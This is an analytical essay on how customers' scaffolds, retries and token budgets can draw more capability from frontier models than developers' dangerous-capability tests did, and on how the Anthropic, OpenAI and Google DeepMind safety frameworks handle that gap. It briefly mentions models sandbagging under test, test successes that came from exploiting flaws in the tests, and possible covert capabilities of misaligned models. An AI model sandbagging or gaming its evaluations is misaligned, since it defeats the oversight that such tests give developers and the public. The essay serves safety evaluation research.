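# When customers' scaffolding gets more from an AI model than its developer's safety tests did

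## How a developer judges a model against a threshold, and where the scaffold comes in

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without human help. They use the results to decide how much protection a model needs before release. In these tests, the model usually works through a scaffold (many sources call it a harness), which is software that passes it instructions, runs the commands it writes, keeps a record of its work and stops the run. The company running the test usually supplies its own scaffold.

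After release, customers put the same model into other scaffolds. A customer is anyone outside the developer (the company that trained the model) who builds on the model, including firms, researchers and attackers. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance on a task, and customers sometimes do it better than the developer did. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out of a model and the performance stronger elicitation draws out of the same model. If the gap is large enough, the developer may have released a dangerous model believing it was safe.

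### Frameworks, thresholds and judgments

In a frontier safety framework, a developer sets out in advance which model abilities would worry it, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve frameworks from developers as different as Anthropic, Naver and NVIDIA. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the industry association has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

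These documents center on the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the logic as "if-then": if a model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards, the developer must add them and check that they suffice before deploying the model or training it further.

Developers have to use judgment to decide whether test results show that a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common kinds of test. A developer may compare the new model with an older one that it already considers safe, which takes days. It may test for a single skill that experts regard as the obstacle to real harm, such as laboratory technique in the case of biological weapons. Or it may simulate much of an attack, for instance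 by giving novices a harmless stand-in for the task, some with the model and some without. None of these tests produces a number that a developer can compare directly with a threshold such as "significantly" helping people with basic technical training to make a weapon, so somebody has to decide which score counts. The Forum mentions basing that decision on the performance of human experts with doctorates or on the opinion of specialists.

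A threshold judgment is the developer's decision about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A judgment of "not reached" lets the developer release the model without the stronger safeguards, but a customer with a better scaffold could then push the model past the threshold. Careful developers therefore leave a safety margin between the test result and the threshold to allow for later gains.

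### The parts of a scaffold

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) counts a system as a scaffold, or harness, only if it has a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; tools; some management of the text the model sees; and some control that does not rely on the model following instructions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Each part of the harness can raise a score while the model stays the same.

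In each turn, the scaffold's loop sends the model the current state of the task, finds the command in its reply, runs the command and returns the output. Without tools, a model looking for a flaw in a program can only reason about the code, but with a debugger it can crash the program, read the error and try something else.

Memory matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and long tasks exceed that limit. Some scaffolds let the agent keep notes in files. Many use compaction, which shortens the agent's record of its work so that a long run can continue without losing important information. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues had the model summarise its earlier turns whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens (a token is a short piece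 of text, often part of a word). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges when the scaffold used compaction. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which an agent must carry out a multi-step attack. An agent that finds a password early but has lost it by the time it reaches the machine it unlocks fails for a reason that has little to do with its hacking skill.

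The token budget caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens on their main benchmarks, ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. On cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

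A scaffold can let an agent retry after a failure, and it can use a verifier, a program or second model that checks whether an attempt succeeded, to signal when a retry is needed. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effects of retries and verification separately, using a scaffold that accepted up to 999 submissions per run. Depending on the condition, the scaffold reported either only that it had saved the model's answer or whether the answer was right. Repeated submission helped on every benchmark. Feedback on correctness helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software repairs, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields.

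A model can also do the checking. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models 45 completed audit spreadsheets to review and correct. Claude Opus 5.5's corrections raised the share that passed every check from 29% to 62%, although they made some sheets worse. When the same model filled in such sheets from scratch, 69% passed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a review pass repairs poor work, but weak evidence that it improves work already as good as the model could make it.

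A scaffold can use its budget to run several copies of a model in parallel. Each copy attempts the whole task or takes a part of it, and the scaffold collects the results. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate parallel attempts helped most on plain question answering and least on tasks where an agent changes an environment step by step and must build on its earlier work. A scaffold may also combine different models, and tests of single models would not measure what they can do together. The Frontier Model Forum raises the case of one model that is good at ideas and another that is good at carrying them out, which together might overcome an obstacle that stops either alone.

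Even so, a customer's scaffold is not necessarily better than the developer's. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that developers now train models using particular scaffolds. Models also tend to take over functions that once needed outside software. Both trends probably favour the developer's own scaffold and should leave customers less to gain from theirs.

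### What retries are worth

The effect of retries is easy to calculate under ideal conditions. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail ten tries in a row with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. Running it ten times therefore raises the chance of at least one success from 20% to about 89%, with no improvement in the model.

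Retries inside a long task help even more. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the agent completes each with probability 90%. It completes all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. If one line of retry logic in the scaffold lets the agent retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%.

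These figures assume that attempts are independent and that a reliable verifier picks out the successes. The calculation for steps also assumes that a failed step does no lasting damage, such as setting off an alarm.

Repeated runs are usually not independent, because they share a prompt, stored state and above all the difficulty of the task, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula then gives an upper limit. Suppose an agent solves each task in one half of a set 40% of the time and never solves any in the other half. Its average is still 20%, but ten tries solve almost all of the first half and none of the second, which is about 50% of the tasks instead of the 89% the formula gives. In the ten-step attack, if the agent fails a step because it lacks some piece of knowledge, a second try fails too and the 35%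 stays the same.

Real agents behave more like this than like coin flips. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models made eight attempts at each of a set of chains of coding requests. They completed 38 to 67% of the chains on the first attempt and 60 to 84% within eight, whereas independent attempts at those rates would have completed more than 97%. When two different models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% if the positions had been unrelated. On the audit tasks of Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time on average and passed all eight attempts on 44% of tasks, where independence would predict about 5%. Retries help on tasks the model gets right only some of the time, and add nothing on tasks it nearly always or never gets right.

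The verifier matters just as much. If it wrongly accepts one bad answer in ten on the earlier task with a 20% success rate, the chance that the first accepted answer in ten tries is correct drops from 89% to about 69%. Without a verifier, the agent has to choose another way, such as taking its most common answer. Bay and Yearick show that on problems where the most common answer is wrong, more attempts make the agent more likely to choose it. The quality of verifiers also varies with the scaffold that produces them. *Veritas* (2026) compared verifiers written by one model in several scaffolds. Their reliability on one benchmark ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

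This caveat matters less for cybersecurity, because an attacker can tell whether an exploit gives access to a machine just by running it.

### Why a passed test is not a ceiling

A test gives a lower bound on a model's capability, because the model can do at least what it did in the test. To judge that the model is "below the threshold", a developer needs an upper bound on what anyone, including future users, will get out of it.

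Retries alone can create a large gap between a developer's test result and what a customer achieves. Suppose a developer gives an agent ten attempts at a dangerous task and all ten fail. The usual estimate of the success rate is then zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) stresses that this does not prove the true rate is zero. An agent with a true success rate of 5% fails ten independent attempts 60% of the time. A customer who gives that agent a hundred independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of at least one success. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate, because a low rate may not stop someone who can afford the failures. It also recommends that evaluators call a score a lower bound if it is still rising when the budget runs out.

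Kaur (2026) quantifies this asymmetry in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. One reproduced success is strong evidence that a model can do something. When successes are rare, a run of failures is almost as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one, so it is almost no evidence about whether some method would work. Kaur still sees value in clean results. If the harmful behaviour occurs at a rate of 1%, requiring 299 clean trials keeps the chance of wrongly certifying the model below 5%. But the certificate covers only the rate under the elicitation method that the tester used. A customer's scaffold is a different elicitation method, so it changes the rate even though the model is the same.

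Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer could get an upper bound on what attackers could do with a model. The developer hires a team to attack the model in place of the people it fears. If the team has more skill, labour and time than the real attackers, its best result bounds what they would reach. A hundred full-time contractors plausibly outdo all the lone terrorists who might try. But they don't outdo the whole community of people who build and publish scaffolds, and the terrorists can download whatever that community publishes later. Redwood Research proposes forecasting such improvements, or repeating the test at intervals with the newest methods. Repeating the test works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still add safeguards, because nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

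All this reduces to a simple condition. A judgment of "below the threshold" holds if

S + G < T,

where S is the developer's score, T is the score that corresponds to the threshold, and G is the gain that customers reach before the developer's next test. If T is 60 and the developer measured 45, the safety margin is 15 points. A customer's gain of 10 leaves the judgment standing, and a gain of 20 breaks it.

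Each term is hard to estimate. T depends on someone's interpretation of a sentence in a framework. S can be too high as well as too low. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but OpenAI reports that the figure fell to about 6 once reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. G is a future gain on the dangerous task itself, and a gain on an ordinary coding benchmark is only a hint of it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests adding a buffer for better techniques and setting an expiry date on test results. An earlier expiry date can partly replace the buffer, because customers gain less in three months than in twelve.

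### Three comparisons

Evidence about G comes from experiments that look alike and measure different things.

Running the same model in two scaffolds measures the scaffold's effect. Guo and colleagues collected public results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Among the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product (58.0%), and highest in a scaffold named Meta-Harness (76.4%). GPT-5 scored highest in OpenAI's own Codex CLI. A developer's own product can therefore produce its model's best or worst score, and it may not be the scaffold the company uses for safety tests. Guo and colleagues warn that the submissions also differ in prompts, versions and budgets.

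Comparing different models in the same scaffold measures progress between models, not G. In the scaffold Terminus 2, scores on the same benchmark rose from 35.2% for GPT-5 to 54.0% for GPT-5.2 and 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. A customer who switches to a newer model and a new scaffold at the same time, then credits the scaffold with the whole improvement, is counting progress between models as part of G.

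Running the same model in the same scaffold at two token budgets measures the effect of the budget. That effect belongs in G, because customers can use more tokens than a test did. AISI made both this comparison and the one between models on its cyber ranges. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, eighteen months later. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

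A new scaffold often comes with a bigger token budget. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2, where it read a median of 79,000 tokens per attempt, and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, where it read a median of 755,000. Nobody can tell from those figures how much of the 13.5-point gain came from better design and how much from more reading. The split doesn't affect the threshold judgment, since the customer gets the whole gain. It does affect the remedy, because a developer can match a customer's token budget by paying for the tokens but can't build every scaffold its customers will think of.

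## What developers' frameworks say about scaffolds built by others

When a developer judges that a model is below a threshold, it is also forecasting G, the gain that customers will reach before the next test. In their safety frameworks, developers commit, or decline to commit, to how they will make that forecast and when they will check it. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the most useful to follow closely because the company has published nine versions since September 2023 and logged its reasons for many of the changes.

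### Anthropic's fixed numbers

The first version of Anthropic's policy contained figures that an outsider could in principle have checked. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the original method called for using 1% of compute for elicitation, keeping a 6× buffer below each threshold and testing again every three months.

The buffer was a multiple of effective compute, which counts both training computation and improvements in training methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as the point where a model does as well on the relevant tasks as the earlier one would have done with K times the training computation. With a 6× buffer, the tests should raise an alarm while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. If the developer tests again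 whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, that leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 for everything else that could improve results between tests, including better scaffolds.

Effective compute is a much better unit for larger training runs than for scaffolds. In principle, a developer could convert a scaffold's gain into effective compute by estimating how much more training would have produced the same gain with the old scaffold. But Anthropic conceded in 2025 that it had no metric for the effect of such improvements and counted them in months instead.

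Anthropic did not fully keep to its own numbers. Its page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a review of the first year, written in October 2024. One round of tests finished three days late because the teams used the time to improve their elicitation. Some tests lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) or chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning before answering). In one domain, Anthropic did not design the tests to establish the 6× buffer and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company considered the risk minimal in every case, which may well be right for the models of 2024. But both techniques were easy to use and widely known, and a customer could have applied them on the day of release, so part of G already existed when Anthropic ran its tests.

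### From numbers to forecasts

Version 2.0, of October 2024, dropped the 1% figure and the 6× buffer. Anthropic instead promised to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. The company wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to run tests often instead of improving them.

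These are fair reasons. A 6× buffer that nobody knows how to measure gives little protection. But the change had two drawbacks that the changelog leaves out. An auditor with access to the accounts can check whether a company used 1% of its compute on elicitation, whereas "expected efforts" depend on whose efforts the company has in mind. The six-month interval also gives customers twice as long to improve their scaffolds, with no stated margin to cover the extra time.

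By version 2.2, of May 2025, the new approach had become a fairly detailed procedure that required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A post-training enhancement is anything that gets more out of a model after its main training, and a footnote elsewhere in the policy lists agent scaffolding as an example.

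Both qualifications in that sentence reduce G. "Widely accessible" covers techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. This excludes an attack platform that a security company spends a year building for itself, but it would cover the company's methods once they were published. "Surprising" excludes gains that nobody foresaw, which are also the most likely to make a judgment wrong.

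On elicitation, Anthropic had to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. The researchers were to test versions without the safety training that might hide an ability, on the assumption that attackers could jailbreak the model (talk it out of its safeguards) or steal it. Anthropic would "consider" the possible gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) and expert prompting, but the minimum it promised to carry out was basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and refusing less. A tester could therefore comply by estimating what a strong scaffold would add, without building one.

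The procedure then called for a forecast of how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve, and how well the model would do on the same tasks when the next round of tests began. This forecast is the closest any version came to writing down G. Anthropic called the forecasts informal and said the underlying estimates were very difficult to make.

Version 2.2 also left a different kind of margin by starting with an easier test. To rule out that a model could do the work of an AI researcher, Anthropic would first test whether it could handle a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails those tasks is presumably far from replacing a researcher, whatever scaffold a customer puts around it. This margin doesn't need to be converted into compute, but it disappears once models pass the easier test. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude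 Opus 4.6 had not reached its research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows how subjective this judgment is. Models had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's account refers to what the model might do within three months "with modest scaffolding or tooling improvements", so the question of G did come up, and was answered by staff opinion. These staff work with the model every day and have probably learned more about its weaknesses than any benchmark would show, but they know much less about what outsiders will build.

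### From forecasts to reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The main text of version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has no rule on elicitation, buffers or scaffolds. These topics appear only in the changelog, where it describes what earlier versions required. Anthropic explains that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

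The evidence now goes into a Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. Each report must cover all the models publicly available on a given date, present evaluations and other evidence of what they can do, explain whether Anthropic believes they have crossed a threshold, and assess the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models that they "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to address such doubts in a set way. It now promises to publish its reasoning, and readers must judge whether its tests brought out enough of the model's capabilities.

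Whether this is weaker depends a good deal on who reads the report. METR had access to a private version of the August report and to other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research. An outside reviewer who can say that in public is worth more than a promise to "consider" scaffolding. But version 3.4 requires outside review only in some circumstances, such as when a report covers models past the AI research threshold and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it.

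Version 3 also loosened the link between a threshold and the consequences of reaching it. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It can also now judge that a threshold has been met without testing a particular model. In November 2026 it declared its AI research threshold met based on "what we expect from future models", according to the stock market filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

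Neither version 2.2 nor version 3.4 of the policy has a threshold for cyberattacks. Version 2.2, from 2025, listed cyber operations among the abilities to keep assessing. The table of thresholds in version 3.4, from 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. A customer who builds a much better hacking agent around a Claude model may change how dangerous the model is, but the agent can't overturn a judgment about a cyber threshold, because the policy doesn't set one.

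### OpenAI's cyber thresholds and its "lower bound"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets cybersecurity thresholds at two levels. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

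A model reaches the Critical level if, as a "tool-augmented model", it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking such targets from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

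The phrase "tool-augmented" makes the scaffold part of what the threshold measures. A model that finds no zero-days in a plain chat window, but finds them reliably with a debugger and somewhere to run code, meets the first part of the definition. The wording doesn't require the tools to be OpenAI's. The High threshold is less explicit, but it describes an effect on cyber operations, and a customer's scaffold that automated a whole attack would be strong evidence of that effect. The biological thresholds also count whatever a scaffold adds as the model's contribution, because OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, which predate today's agent scaffolds.

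OpenAI's testing rules go further than Anthropic's did. OpenAI wants its evaluations to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could extract, so it tests with the "best presently-available scaffolds" and with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. This is a stronger commitment than considering what scaffolds might add, because using a bare loop when a better scaffold was available would break it. But it covers only scaffolds available to OpenAI at the time of testing, which leaves out better ones that may appear within months and private ones inside security firms.

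OpenAI treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving. It commits to accounting for that uncertainty, but gives no buffer, forecast or method for doing so.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has changed in much the same way as Anthropic's. The first version, from May 2024, set a goal of running new tests with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version replaced those figures with a promise to test the most powerful models regularly.

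Google DeepMind's framework differs in substance from the others on two points. First, Google DeepMind seeks to test a model with suitable scaffolding so that the tests are more likely to cover the systems people later build with it. Those systems include ordinary customers' products, whereas the other frameworks discuss outside scaffolds in terms of attackers. Second, the framework uses an alert threshold, a score set low enough that reaching it indicates the model may reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests.

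Under the condition S + G < T, an alert threshold is an estimate of T − G. If T is 60 and the developer expects customers to gain at most 15 points before the next test, the alert threshold should be 45. This rightly puts the safety margin in the decision about which score counts. It works only if someone can justify the 15-point estimate, and the framework gives no rule for making one. The framework does allow the company to lower the alert threshold or test more often if progress suggests that the buffer has become too small.

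### Can a lower bound support "below the threshold"?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who founded AI Lab Watch, a website on AI companies' safety practices, has objected that a lower bound cannot support a judgment that a model is below a threshold. Logically, he is right, because that judgment needs an upper bound. Suppose the High threshold corresponds to solving 30 of 40 hacking exercises, and a model solves 18 in the best scaffold its developer could find. The same model might still solve 35 in a customer's scaffold.

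The best reply comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which treated the test result as one premise among several. Anthropic also had to allow for what realistic attackers could add and forecast how much elicitation would improve before the next round of testing. If the forecast in the example is a gain of 5, the total is 23, and until the developer tests again it can defend the claim that the model is below the threshold. An argument from a lower bound, a forecast and an expiry date is reasonable, and most judgments about future risk take this form.

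But the conclusion then depends mostly on the forecast, which was the weakest part of the procedure. If a forecast gain of 5 could just as easily be 15, the total could be anywhere from 23 to 33, either below or above the threshold. The reply therefore works only if the developer has some evidence about the size of the error. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's text than it did to Anthropic's, because OpenAI concedes that the result is a lower bound and doesn't say what else goes into the judgment.

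When a model may be sandbagging, meaning that it performs differently under test than in real conditions, OpenAI calls for either elicitation that overcomes the problem or "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored. It gives no matching instruction for a model that scored low because its test scaffold was weak. It is hard to see why the two cases should differ, since in both the developer's score is too low and a customer may later get a higher one.

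A developer can also avoid the objection by treating a model as though it has crossed a threshold, without judging whether it has. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to do this if it could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Within days of that version taking effect, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice make a weapon.

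Once the safeguards are in place, a customer's better scaffold can no longer make that judgment wrong. This is by far the safest response to an uncertain G, and it is practical when it means only some extra filtering that inconveniences a few biologists. It is harder at higher levels of the scale. Treating a model as Critical on suspicion alone would require OpenAI to halt development, which would give the company a strong reason to treat its lower bound on the model's capabilities as an upper bound.

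### Who has to test again

If a customer publishes a much better scaffold a week after a model's release, none of these frameworks requires the developer to rerun its tests in response. Some set a schedule that would eventually require new tests, and the others leave the timing to the developer.

| Framework | What sets off another look | What follows from the new scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Three months | Tests within three months |
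| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Six months of accumulated elicitation methods, or a fourfold rise in effective compute | Tests at six months, or earlier if the responsible officer chooses |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months | A new written assessment, with no rule that the tests be new |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A new or significantly changed deployment | Reassessment as needed |
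| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Regular tests, at no fixed interval | Earlier tests if the company thinks its buffer is too small |

Version 2.2 came closest to a duty to retest because of outside scaffolds. Its retesting schedule applied to existing models as well as new ones, and Anthropic expressly counted agent scaffolding among the improvements that accumulate. But the interval was the same however much scaffolds had improved. A jump in the first month could go unexamined for five more, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, used a discretionary power to order tests sooner. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training until the stronger safeguards were ready, but this did not stop customers from improving their scaffolds around a model already released.

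Version 3.4 may require reports more often, and they must cover every publicly available model, including old ones. Its triggers for extra analysis between reports concern new models. They are the public release of a significantly more capable model and the discovery that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. For an old model, Anthropic could satisfy the text by presenting the original test results, along with any other consideration material to the risk. A famous new scaffold would surely qualify, but Anthropic decides what is material.

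OpenAI's triggers for testing also depend on its own actions. Its framework applies to new frontier models, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. A much better agent can count as a new deployment and lead to testing if OpenAI ships it, but if a customer builds the same agent on the same model, the only provision that applies is OpenAI's general commitment to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

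All of these promises are voluntary, and a developer can miss a testing deadline or change the interval between tests. Anthropic extended its interval from three months to six after one round of tests finished three days late.

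## Early attempts to size a safety margin

To forecast G, a developer needs evidence of how much people usually add to a finished model. Two studies, from December 2023 and March 2024, tried to provide it. The models they covered are now several generations old, so the figures are out of date. Later researchers have extended and criticised the methods, but nobody seems to have produced a better general estimate.

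### Measuring gains in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as letting a model browse the web, showing it solved examples or choosing the best of many answers. Inventors had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, and ten points on a mathematics test may be worth much more or less than ten points on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted the improvements into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model with training compute C reaches some score using the technique, and a plain model needs training compute C′ to reach the same score, then

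CEG = C′ / C.

They searched published results, rather than running experiments, for smaller models that beat larger ones with the help of a technique, and usually took the ratio of training compute as a lower bound on the CEG. Most techniques had an estimated CEG above 5, and several were above 20. Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the study, gave the typical range as 5 to 30 in a summary with the same title. Adding a technique usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, though some techniques made the model about 100 times as expensive to run. Anthropic's former 6× buffer left a factor of 1.5 for such improvements, which looks small compared with these gains.

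Their summary table gives a CEG for only one scaffold, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS). In LATS, a model writes several candidate solutions, tests them, reflects on what went wrong and continues from the most promising one. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but common estimates are 2 × 10^24 operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4 is 10 times larger, so the CEG is above 10. Running LATS took up to 80 times the usual computation, because it tried five candidates at each of up to eight stages and called the model twice for each (5 × 8 × 2 = 80).

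This result depends on which GPT-4 score is used for comparison. In a follow-up to the study, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos list a score of 86.9% for GPT-3.5 in LATS and published scores of 67%, 80%, 82% and 87% for plain GPT-4 on the same exercises. GPT-3.5 in LATS beats all but the last of these. On HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from several documents, Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG of LATS at about 400, compared with 10 on the earlier exercises. GPT-4's tenfold advantage in compute added 15 points on HotpotQA, and LATS gained 39 points over a simpler agent, so they calculated 10^(39/15) ≈ 400. They called this estimate very uncertain because it extends a line through two data points.

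A CEG can also be high because extra training compute helped unusually little. Asking Google's PaLM models to reason step by step had a CEG of about 9 on some mathematics benchmarks. But Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little data for its size, so the extra compute appeared to help less than it could have. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with results from Anthropic's models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. The eighth figure was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

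Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, for instance by lowering the success rate at which a dangerous task counts as passed, but did not say how large it should be. They thought a developer could use a smaller buffer if it monitored how customers used the model and could cut off risky uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for governments, described their finding as an improvement of "approximately" 5×. That wording presents the figure as a typical value, although the underlying estimates were mostly lower bounds, on benchmarks that the techniques' inventors had often chosen.

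### METR's measurement

METR took the more direct approach of building agents and counting how often they succeeded. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a server, writing a small web service, estimating unknown quantities and answering research questions. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight. Cybersecurity made up 2%, from two exercises their publisher rated "Very Easy". Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its success rate had stopped rising.

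METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which provided a command line and Python. It compared the base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, with the March and June 2023 releases. It then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. One variant used OpenAI's own format for chat and tool calls. Another added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate variant, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second copy, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best.

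| Agent | Tasks solved (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, METR's most elaborate scaffold | 38 ± 6% |

OpenAI's later training added 26 points, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents did worse than METR's basic agent with the same model.

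METR concluded that developers should train a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it for danger. It tentatively concluded that outsiders could not easily make a dramatic difference after that training. It called the results inconclusive and expected "substantial headroom" to remain.

The measurement was meant to inform safety margins, but METR never derived one from it. In an example protocol for testing autonomous agents, METR (2024) told developers to adjust a measured score for later elicitation and referred them to the experiment for rough estimates, but didn't recommend an amount. The protocol converts an agent's successes into a "horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the agent can handle. Its only firm figure was a low threshold of one hour. METR thought that a model with a measured horizon below this was unlikely to pose more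 than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold scale-up. Using this threshold doesn't require an estimate of G, because the margin comes from the gap between a one-hour task and a catastrophe. However, it provides no guidance on models with horizons above one hour.

In companion guidelines, METR (2024) asked evaluators to declare that their safety margin was sufficient, and suggested having another team try to beat their result afterwards. Having a second team check is a better idea than setting any particular margin, because repeated checks would show how far off such forecasts usually are. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and said in its *Autonomy evals guide* that the elicitation experiment would give only "very approximate estimates".

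### What an 8-point gain can support

METR's 8-point gain was not statistically significant, but a safety margin based on it would need to be larger than 8 points, because it has to cover the upper end of the range of plausible gains. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 8 ± 8.5 points, so the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points, twice the estimate. The agents attempted the same tasks, which probably narrows this range somewhat.

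METR also could not test LATS or similar agents, because they submit several answers and learn from the feedback on each, which its tasks did not allow. So METR's 8 points exclude the one kind of scaffold for which Davidson and colleagues had a figure. This omission is important because attackers often get such feedback.

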